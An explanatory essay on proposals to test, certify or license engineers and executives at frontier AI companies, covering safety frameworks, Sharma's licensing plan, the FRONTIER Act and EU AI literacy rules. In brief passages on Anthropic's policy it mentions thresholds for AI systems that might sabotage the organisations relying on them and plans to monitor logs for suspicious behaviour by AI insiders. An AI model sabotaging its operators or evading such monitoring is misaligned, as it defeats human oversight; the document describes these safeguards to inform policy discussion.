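# Examining AI executives and engineers on safety documents

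## What it would mean to examine the staff of an AI company

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many of them have published rules for handling the dangers those models could pose. An examination requirement would make people at these companies, from the engineers who train the models to the executives who approve their release, pass a test on those rules to get or keep their jobs. Reactor operators and airline pilots already take tests of this kind. The reasoning is that a written safety rule does little good if the people who are supposed to apply it don't know what it requires. It is much less clear whether passing a test would lead them to apply it.

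Such a firm is usually called a frontier company. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. A law requiring frontier staff to sit an examination would have the same problem, since it would have to specify which companies it covers.

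### What the documents contain

The examination would cover safety documents, in which a frontier company sets rules for handling risk or reports on it. The main one is the safety framework, a published policy in which the company states which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it must do when a model reaches them. Others are system cards (reports on the testing of a particular model), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) and incident reports.

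According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. A single examination for the whole industry would therefore have limited common ground to test.

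Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example of a current framework. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for the automation of research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains a large part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

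Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scale-up" is ninefold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year. A candidate who answered eighteenfold, or who thought the threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity, would have misunderstood it.

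Once a model or a trend meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or artificial. It also plans to run ambitious security research projects, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better than the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes at finding ways around its safeguards. It will publish the findings, subject to review by at least one independent party. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but declines to commit to following them alone.

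Anthropic's own experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) give final approval. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what the company will do next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

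*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, but only a reader who knows that the threshold can be met in two ways would see why. METR, which had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way, and perfect knowledge of the policy would not have settled that disagreement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating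 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

The texts are also long, and they change. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models alone runs to more than sixty pages, and the introduction lists changes to the company's thresholds since the previous report, including the one for automated research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the older one too, according to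 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A pass from January could be out of date by summer, so staff would need to requalify, repeating the training and testing to stay in their roles.

### Training, tests, certificates and licences

People who propose to "train", "certify" or "license" AI staff are proposing different things, as the example of driving shows. Driving lessons are training. If a rule makes them mandatory, the learner satisfies it by attending, whatever she has learned. The driving test is a competence test, in which an examiner compares her knowledge and skill with a standard. She can pass or fail regardless of how many lessons she has taken. A motoring association may later give her a certificate in advanced driving. Certification of this kind is a recognised body's statement that she has shown a defined competence. She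 can legally drive without the certificate but not without a licence, which is permission from a public authority. The authority or a court can take the licence away.

An examination requirement could be part of several of these arrangements. A frontier company could include one in its hiring rules, an independent body could set the exam and issue certificates, or a state could require a pass for a personal licence, which is roughly what the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed for AI engineers. The choice matters most when someone fails. If the company sets and marks the test, it also decides what happens to a vice-president who fails, whereas a licensing authority could bar her from the work, either for failing or, years later, for misconduct.

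Current practice at frontier companies falls short of this. Anthropic has committed to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have ordinary clearance. The governance section of its policy contains eight measures, including a channel for reporting breaches and a yearly outside check on procedure, but none of them tests whether anyone has understood the reports.

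### Licences for companies and models

Most proposals for "AI licensing" since 2023 do not concern individual competence. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing the deployment of frontier models and possibly their development. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith would attach conditions on information security, model testing and monitoring after release. The security conditions include programmes against insider threats, which come closest to examining staff but deal more with loyalty and access than with knowledge.

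The word "certification" can mislead in the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. The plan is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company would seek authorisation before a large training run, agree with the regulator during training on the requirements for release, and then run experiments to show that the model meets them. The regulator would therefore be certifying the model. Aviation authorities also license pilots, through a separate procedure with separate standards, but the AI proposals have mostly borrowed only the certification of aircraft.

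The most prominent recent proposal follows the same pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on choices by the people who build it. That premise would equally support examining those people, but none of his five principles for legislation calls for this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the principles as risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release or an internal training run. The proposal does mention licences, but for the outside organisations that would do the testing.

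A regulator could combine the two approaches by licensing a company on condition that certain named employees pass an examination. The company would be penalised for ignoring the condition, and an employee who failed would lose the post but keep any legal right to work elsewhere.

### From a passed test to a changed decision

An examination reduces risk only if a series of other steps happens before and after the candidate takes it. The table lists these steps for one employee, using Anthropic's research threshold as the example.

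| Link | What it involves | Can a test check it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | She reads the policy and the latest risk report | No, though a good score makes it likely |
| Understanding | She knows why double a ninefold rate is 81-fold | Yes |
| Memory | She still knows it eight months later | Only on the day of the test |
| Recognition | She notices, in ordinary benchmark results, that progress may have doubled | In part, with realistic scenarios |
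| Authority and incentive | She can raise the alarm or delay work, and won't suffer for it | No |
| Action | She does it | No, except in a simulation |
| Change of course | The company applies the safeguards | No |

As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the seven links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 48% of the time. An examination that made understanding, memory and recognition certain would raise this to about 66%, and the gain would be larger if those three links were weaker than the others to begin with. The links are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because an employee who expects nobody to listen has less reason to read the document carefully.

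AI companies do sometimes act on test results, and they can do so quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the higher of two thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The company requires strong safeguards before release at the lower threshold, High, and also during development at Critical. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The episode is not evidence about examinations, though, because the decision came from specialists and managers whose job was to watch for such capabilities.

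Researchers who study workplace training have a standard four-level scale for such effects, which Donald Kirkpatrick of the University of Wisconsin set out in a series of articles beginning in 1959. Reaction is what participants think of the training. Learning is what they know or can do afterwards. Behaviour is what they do differently at work, which specialists also call transfer of training. Results are the consequences for the organisation, such as fewer accidents or, in a frontier AI company, fewer missed thresholds and faster incident reports.

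An examination score measures learning, the second level, but the claim that examinations make AI safer concerns behavior and results, the third and fourth. A study that reports high marks or satisfied participants doesn't settle that claim. Results are especially hard to measure for frontier AI because the outcomes that matter most are rare disasters, and a company may have none for years through luck alone. The scale also doesn't measure authority or incentives. If employees learn the material but behave as before, the four measurements alone won't show whether the course was poor or the workplace discouraged people from using what they learned.

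### Engineers and executives

The chain tends to break in different places for different people. An engineer may not know that her result bears on a threshold, or whom to tell. A test addresses this problem, provided she also has a way to report what she knows. Anthropic, for example, lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and to more than one recipient, and it gives the board a summary every quarter.

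Ignorance is a less likely explanation for what an executive does. Anthropic's chief executive approves the risk reports and, with the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, so he almost certainly knows what it contains. He also has competitors, investors and a release schedule, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. If the link of authority and incentive holds only one time in five and the other invented numbers stay the same, the whole chain holds about 11% of the time, and the perfect examination raises that to 15%.

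Executives can also change which answers are right. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy so that it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable one (The Indian Express, *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the new text was a plan of action that the company could alter at any time, so everything depended on trust. That reading is harsher than necessary, since the board has to approve changes and the company publishes them. But the power to change the policy still limits any examination of executives, who would be answering questions about rules they help to write.

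The division isn't exact, since a finance chief may know very little about capability thresholds, and an engineer with shares in the company also has a stake in the next release. For the most senior people, though, Anthropic itself emphasizes restraint more than instruction. It recommends that companies across the industry, at the research threshold, have internal controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how they may use the company's models.

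## Proposals to license, certify or test the people who build AI

An engineer who understands a safety rule may have no power to apply it, and passing an examination won't give her that power. One answer is to make her a member of a licensed profession, like a doctor or a civil engineer, with duties that her employer can't override. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues for this in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She would let only licensed engineers build commercial AI products. They would have to prove their competence to get a licence and could lose it for irresponsible work, which would give them both a motive and an excuse to disobey a bad order.

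### Why engineers and not companies

Sharma begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers took only months to produce hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing the disease, predicting its spread and caring for patients. They built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. One review she cites found none of 62 models fit for clinical use. She attributes the failure to bad data, weak methods and bias, but also to the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals. An examination in statistics might have caught some of the bad methods, but it would have done little to prevent the sales, because people can sell a product even when they know it isn't ready.

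Sharma doesn't trust companies, governments or courts, acting alone, to prevent such harm. Companies are racing each other and profit from speed. Governments lack the expertise to regulate design decisions in detail, and industry can win them over. People who sue technology companies often lose, either because they struggle to prove how an opaque system caused their injury or because of Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many claims over content. Even a successful lawsuit comes after the damage. Engineers, by contrast, understand the design decisions and are present when they are made.

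In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Sharma (2023) responds to readers who think that building AI starts with the board and the executives. She writes that boards and executives lack the technical knowledge to judge whether their plans are feasible or wise. She compares them to a hospital's board, which sets the budget but can't cut it so deeply that physicians would have to commit malpractice. The comparison fits a frontier company less well. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a licence for engineers might not cover either of them.

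Sharma draws a partial solution from civil engineering. In 1981, a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he wasn't managing, assuming that the colleague in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would have an AI profession adopt the same rule, making whoever gives final approval to a product responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

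At a frontier company, the seal could matter more than the examination. If a risk report needed a licensed engineer's seal, Anthropic would have to get its two approvers licensed or give final approval to someone who was. The rule would also still work as research became automated, because the engineer who signed would be responsible for work done by AI systems as well as by her colleagues. She might reasonably refuse to sign anything she didn't have time to check.

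### Getting the licence and losing it

Sharma proposes that Congress create a federal licensing board that includes practising engineers and members of the public, and that the board decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, and configuring one probably would too. She leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the model would count. The board could change the boundaries over time or create several grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do work once reserved for physicians.

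The scheme would exempt academic research and open-source work. Sharma argues that engineers exploring new technology in research laboratories aren't building systems for the public, just as physicians studying a treatment in a laboratory aren't practising medicine. This exemption would be a problem at a frontier company, where much of the work is research and some of the danger comes before any product exists. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's research threshold both apply to work inside the company, which a licence limited to commercial products could miss. The open question about testing matters here too, because the people who test models for dangerous capabilities produce the results the thresholds depend on.

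Many good universities already teach AI, with similar courses, but very few of their programmes require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make such courses compulsory. Candidates would then have to demonstrate competence before entering the profession, but her detailed description of the process doesn't specify an exam. In the 2023 article she lists "Will there be a licensing exam?" among the questions for the licensing body to settle, along with whether applicants need a degree or work experience and whether the licence ever expires. Under her proposal, AI engineers could therefore be fully licensed without taking an exam.

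Any test would presumably cover the profession's own technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for such standards is the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, trying out draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism. She finds the existing AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Association for Computing Machinery thin in comparison.

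When people are tested on their company's safety framework, executives can rewrite the rules on which they are examined. Standards from outside the company would remove that weakness, but they would be slower to change, since a company can revise its own framework several times a year. Sharma expects experts to update standards faster than legislators do, and she is probably right, but a standard that can end people's careers has to stay unchanged long enough for them to learn it.

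She also takes the disciplinary system from medicine. A colleague or a member of the public complains, the board investigates, and serious cases go to a hearing with a right of appeal. The board can revoke or suspend a licence, restrict it to certain work, order more training, issue a fine or put the engineer on probation. One example of misconduct in the 2023 article is failing to audit training data for privacy violations. Injured people could also sue an engineer for malpractice, and they would have a better chance of finding out what went wrong if the profession required engineers to document their decisions.

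### How a licence could help an engineer refuse an order

If a manager orders something the profession has agreed is unacceptable, an engineer who obeys risks a malpractice suit and her livelihood. She can therefore tell the manager that she isn't allowed to do it. A manager who insists exposes the company to liability too. Sharma also expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give the company another reason to back down. Sharma's example is releasing highly capable models as open source, which lets anyone download and modify them. If the profession prohibited this, Meta couldn't force its engineers to do it.

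If an engineer refuses work for reasons of conscience, her employer can look for someone with fewer scruples. Licensing addresses this problem when the law allows only licensed engineers to do the work and puts them all under the same prohibition, because any replacement must also refuse.

The prohibition has to be clear, though, and Sharma would hold AI engineers to customary care, the standard by which courts judge doctors, which may prevent that. Under this standard, a jury has to defer to expert opinion about accepted practice, and an engineer who follows a minority school of thought commits no malpractice as long as responsible authorities support it. Sharma counts this as a benefit, because most decisions at the cutting edge have more than one right answer. But it also lets an employer get around the prohibition. If one engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to release and a respectable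 group of experts disagrees, the manager can give the job to an engineer who belongs to that group.

Many disputes about frontier safety are between informed people. For example, they disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold, and a disciplinary board could hardly have punished either side. The power to refuse would be most useful against plain negligence, such as skipping a test that everyone agrees is necessary.

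Sharma also hopes that professional duties would reduce secrecy. She points to aviation, where professional associations encourage pilots, airlines and manufacturers to share information about safety incidents, and to the American Medical Association, which condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain. An engineer could cite such a duty when asking to discuss a serious risk with people at other companies. A frontier company would sometimes have a legitimate objection, because details of how a model evaded its safeguards can help attackers. The profession would need rules on what its members may disclose and to whom.

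### The charge of protectionism

Licensed professions can use their powers to keep competitors out, and critics say that licensing does this without improving quality. Sharma partly agrees. She calls the reasons for licensing barbers and hair braiders dubious at best, and quotes a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that bad licences don't discredit every licence. Even severe critics accept that some are worth their cost, especially where customers can't judge the quality of the work, and she thinks AI is such a case. Economists have studied other occupations to see whether licensing improves quality in practice.

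Sharma bases her remedies on failures in the regulation of American medicine. Doctors let state legislatures write standards of care into law, where they went out of date, so she says Congress should not do the same for AI. Medical boards are short of money and staff and tolerate poor work, so Congress should fund the AI board properly, make its disciplinary process transparent, and give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Practising doctors hold majorities on many medical boards and use them to limit entry to the profession, so Sharma would appoint lay members to the AI board and as many non-practising engineers as practising ones. The government could also bring antitrust cases against a board that abused its position, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision about dentists in North Carolina.

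These safeguards depend on a competent and independent federal government, but Sharma's argument for a profession starts from her doubt that the government is either. The two positions are compatible, since supervising a board takes less technical skill than writing rules for training models. The risk of capture seems greater than in medicine. Doctors work for thousands of hospitals and practices, whereas a few companies employ many of the people who know how to train a frontier model. The board's practising members would probably come from those companies, and some of its non-practising members might have worked for them or own their shares.

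Sharma, by contrast, thinks licences for companies and models would entrench the incumbents by drawing talent to them. A personal licence is portable, so an engineer could leave a large company, show investors her credentials and start a competitor. That may well help someone who wants to build a medical product. At the frontier, however, the main obstacle to training a rival model is the cost, which a credential doesn't reduce.

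### What happened when Texas licensed software engineers

US states and engineering bodies had already tried something close to the solution Sharma calls "wholly overlooked", but for software. Hadley (2022) recounts this history in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* and draws a discouraging conclusion for AI. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Practitioners disliked the idea, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computing society, opposed licensing as "premature" and doubted that it would make software better or more dependable.

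The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which prepares the tests for US engineering licences, added a national examination in software engineering in 2013. It offered the examination five times, to 81 people in total, and ended it in April 2019. Hadley, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, says licensing probably failed because few people outside Texas were interested, Texas allowed broad exemptions, and enforcement was limited.

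She doubts that AI developers would do better. Data science is not yet a clearly defined occupation, so it is hard to say what a licence should certify. Following Mittelstadt, a critic of AI ethics codes, she adds that developers have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in medicine. Most of them work for companies that have duties to shareholders and limit what developers can do.

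Hadley's own ratings are less bleak. She compares nine policies for responsible AI by their potential impact, the barriers to adopting them and the chance that organisations would use them voluntarily. She gives licensing or certifying developers a medium rating for impact, with high barriers and a low chance of voluntary use. She rates the potential impact of audits before deployment and accountability afterwards as high, but they also face high barriers. The ratings are her judgements based on the literature, not measurements.

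Hadley says professional societies should give licensing or certification high priority and federal agencies should give it some, but she recommends no investment by Congress or the states. She and Sharma disagree more about how to begin than about whether competence matters. Sharma wants a federal law covering a whole profession, while Hadley would have the professional societies work with federal agencies to develop a narrow certificate, learning from the earlier failures.

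### Would a compulsory licence do better?

The figure of 81 candidates is weaker evidence against Sharma's plan than it looks. Almost everyone who writes software in the United States can do so without a licence, so engineers had little to gain from taking the examination. Sharma's plan would require a licence to do the job, so engineers would have to take an examination.

The Texas experience is more troubling for the plan because Texas did pass a law. The law changed few people's working lives because it had broad exemptions and little enforcement. Employers and engineers who saw no use for a voluntary credential are unlikely to welcome a compulsory one, and they would probably ask Congress for exemptions too. Sharma's exemption for research would be an obvious place to start. A company could describe much of its work as research, and if the board accepted the description, the engineers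 with the most powerful models might not need a licence. However, Sharma defines the profession by its activities, so a company couldn't avoid the requirement by calling its engineers something else.

Another objection is that licensing is premature. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whose work Sharma draws on, has argued for treating software developers as professionals so that they have a reason to develop proper standards. But Sharma acknowledges that he is sceptical about treating AI engineers the same way, because their field is young and lacks agreed standards. She replies that these are reasons to professionalise it. She argues that every profession began with crude minimum standards and refined them, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. She adds that AI already has some standards. Engineers know how to look for bias in a data set and red-team a system,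 yet some people build models without understanding the basic statistics.

Sharma is more convincing on ordinary AI products. An engineer who tests a diagnostic tool on the patients whose records she used to train it has made an error by any standard, and an examiner could mark her down for it. Questions about frontier safety are harder to write because the companies' frameworks have so little in common. An examiner could test whether an engineer knows her own company's thresholds, but a national board would struggle to say which thresholds a competent engineer ought to use.

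Sharma's scheme also relies on professional societies to write the standards. She mentions the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics as an early step, but the association opposed licensing software engineers. Its members may feel differently about AI. If they don't, Congress could create a board without their help, but the profession would then no longer govern itself in the way Sharma's argument requires.

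### Narrower certificates, oaths and licences for users

Hadley thinks only a narrow mandate, for particular roles, products or industries, could overcome developers' lack of interest. Mittelstadt suggested starting with tools that carry high risks or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. Frontier companies would suit this approach because there are few of them. A regulator could list the roles that need a certificate, such as approving a risk report or running tests for dangerous capabilities, without first defining "AI engineer" for the whole economy, and could check compliance in a handful of offices. This would avoid the problems of definition and enforcement that hurt the Texas scheme, but someone would still have to write the test.

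Voluntary certificates already exist. CertNexus and Udemy have offered programmes in ethical AI, but Hadley describes them as short and apparently little used.

Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, proposes an oath, which is much less demanding than a certificate. Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, calls it the "Hinton Oath", after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and offers a draft of nine promises as a starting point. The promises include never creating tools that people can't oversee, control or reverse, being open about the sources of training data, and asking before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks.

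The oath has no examiner and no penalty for breaking it, and its promise about control shows why it would need both. Researchers disagree about whether people can reliably control the most capable models, so two engineers could sincerely take the same oath and make opposite decisions about the same model. An oath may also have little effect on what engineers decide. Hadley cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which reading the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professionals responded to eleven ethical decisions in software. Taking a public oath may affect people more than reading a code does, but Suskind offers only an analogy with medicine and doesn't test the idea.

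The proposed "AI driver's licence" would be required for users of advanced AI systems, but not for the people who build the models. The proposal is unusually specific about training and testing. The table compares it with the other schemes.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What they must do | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence for AI engineers | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Show competence, in a way the board would choose | A federal board of engineers and lay members | No right to practise; later, anything from a fine to loss of the licence |
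| Narrow certificate for developers | Developers in certain roles, products or industries | Meet a standard that nobody has yet written | Professional societies, working with federal agencies | Possibly a bar on deploying a particular technology |
| Hinton Oath | AI engineers | Recite nine promises | Nobody | None |
| AI driver's licence | Users of advanced AI systems | Take a short course and pass an examination on technical and ethical basics | Independent bodies following an international standard | Penalties for unlicensed users and for companies that let them in |

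None of the four proposals would test whether people at a frontier company know its safety framework or its risk reports, and none is aimed at executives. The federal licence comes closest to covering executives if it includes the rule on seals, because they might then need licences to keep their power of approval.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require instead

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses outside assessment, the approach Hadley rated more highly, and requires the assessors to be competent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it provides the legislative text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it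 as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and over the past three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

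A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safety practices are good enough. The yearly audit only checks whether the company follows its framework. The verification organisation would need a federal licence, and its application would have to set out its assessors' technical qualifications. A Commerce Department official would grant the licence only after finding every element of the applicant's plan adequate. With each report, the lead assessor would sign a statement that the organisation was qualified. The bill specifies no examination even for these assessors, so the official would presumably judge them by their degrees and experience.

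The bill doesn't require developers' own staff to be trained, tested or licensed. The closest clause requires an auditor to assess the company's internal controls each year, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the framework. That clause concerns authority, which an examination can't supply, and a company could satisfy it by appointing a senior person who has ample power but a poor grasp of the framework.

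Other parts of the bill could still lead to an examination. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which have to describe the company's internal governance, and it could try to require staff training or testing as part of that governance. Auditors would have a right of access to personnel, so they could interview engineers to find out what they know. A verification organisation could recommend tests to correct weak governance. A very large developer would then have fourteen days to say in writing what it intended to do. The verifier would give the developer its opinion of that answer, and the developer would have to include the opinion in a report to the government.

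Individuals do face one severe penalty. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the company to suspend or restrict its development or use. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive would have good reason to read such an order closely, but the penalty applies only after the government has stepped in, so it doesn't ensure that she understood the company's own thresholds in the months before.

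To make standards uniform, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing or certification, and incident reporting. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, praised its uniform standards in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The ban might cover a state law that stopped a company from training models until outside examiners had certified its staff. A licence for individual engineers looks less likely to be barred, because the bill defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns a model. A company could still argue in court that a rule about who may train its models regulates the company.

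## Training and competence rules AI companies are already under

The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, but frontier companies must already follow several rules about what their staff know. The European Union requires them to help employees understand AI. California requires them to tell some employees how the law protects people who report dangers, and companies that sign an EU code of practice promise to give a similar reminder every year. None of these rules requires an examination. The EU requirement came closest until the EU weakened it in July 2026.

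### The European duty on AI literacy

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff, and anyone else who ran AI systems for them, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". A regulator could at least have asked what level a particular job required and whether the people doing it had reached it.

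The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". A new sentence adds that they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The rest of the duty looks much the same in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Companies must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the systems, and on whom.

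An examination establishes that an individual has reached a specific level, which companies need not guarantee under the new sentence. A company can still set an examination, but a regulator would struggle to require one under Article 4.

In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union says that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. That is a fair reason to relax the rule for a small business that uses a chatbot, but a weak one for the few companies that train frontier models. Lawmakers could have kept the stricter wording for those companies.

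The change matters less than it might seem, because the European Commission had never read the old article strictly. *AI Literacy*, the Commission's set of questions and answers about the original wording, says companies did not have to measure what employees knew. They did not need certificates either, since an internal record of training or other guidance was enough. But the Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and it wanted companies to adapt their teaching to the risks of each system and the experience of each group of employees.

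Engineers had even less to do. When asked whether people with a degree or experience in AI development already counted as literate, the Commission answered "normally yes". Their employer should still ask whether they knew the risks of its own systems and the relevant law and ethics. But an engineer hired to train frontier models would probably have met most of the standard on her first day, without having read the company's safety framework.

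Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, might not require an employee to read her company's safety framework. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Someone could have all of these without knowing any of the framework's capability thresholds. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A team in California working on an unreleased model is therefore probably outside Article 4, although some of the thresholds in companies' frameworks apply to that kind of work.

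### A weaker duty with a stronger enforcer

When the Commission wrote its answers, it expected national authorities to enforce Article 4. It thought penalties would be more likely if someone could show that poor training had led to an incident. For frontier companies, the Omnibus gives most of this enforcement to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, a description that fits ChatGPT and Claude.

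The Office can fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, even those not on the Act's main list of finable breaches. If a company ignores an order to comply, the Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. The EU has made it easier to punish frontier companies that do nothing about literacy, although it has asked less of them in this area.

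During an inspection, the Office's inspectors may also ask staff for "oral or written explanations" of relevant matters and documents, and record the answers. An inspector could ask an engineer what her company's training had taught her about a system's risks, which would be something like an oral examination. But she wouldn't need to pass it to keep her job, and any penalty for gaps in her training would fall on the company. Inspectors can enter offices only in the EU, and many of the people who train frontier models work in the United States.

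Article 4 could still lead to a compulsory test through a binding commitment. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. If the Office suspected a company of neglecting its duty to staff, the company could offer to examine them and, once that commitment was binding, would face fines for breaking it. But the company would have to volunteer the test, and a course with an attendance register would be a less demanding offer.

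The AI Act sets stricter requirements for organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. According to the European Commission, these organisations must ensure that the staff who deal with the system are trained well enough to handle it and to provide human oversight. The Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027. From then on, the Act will require more training for a bank employee who oversees a credit-scoring tool than for the engineer who trained its model.

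### The code of practice for the most capable models

The AI Act sets separate obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Companies can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the code's safety and security chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed it would apply to only about five to fifteen companies.

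The chapter binds only companies that have signed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the guide.

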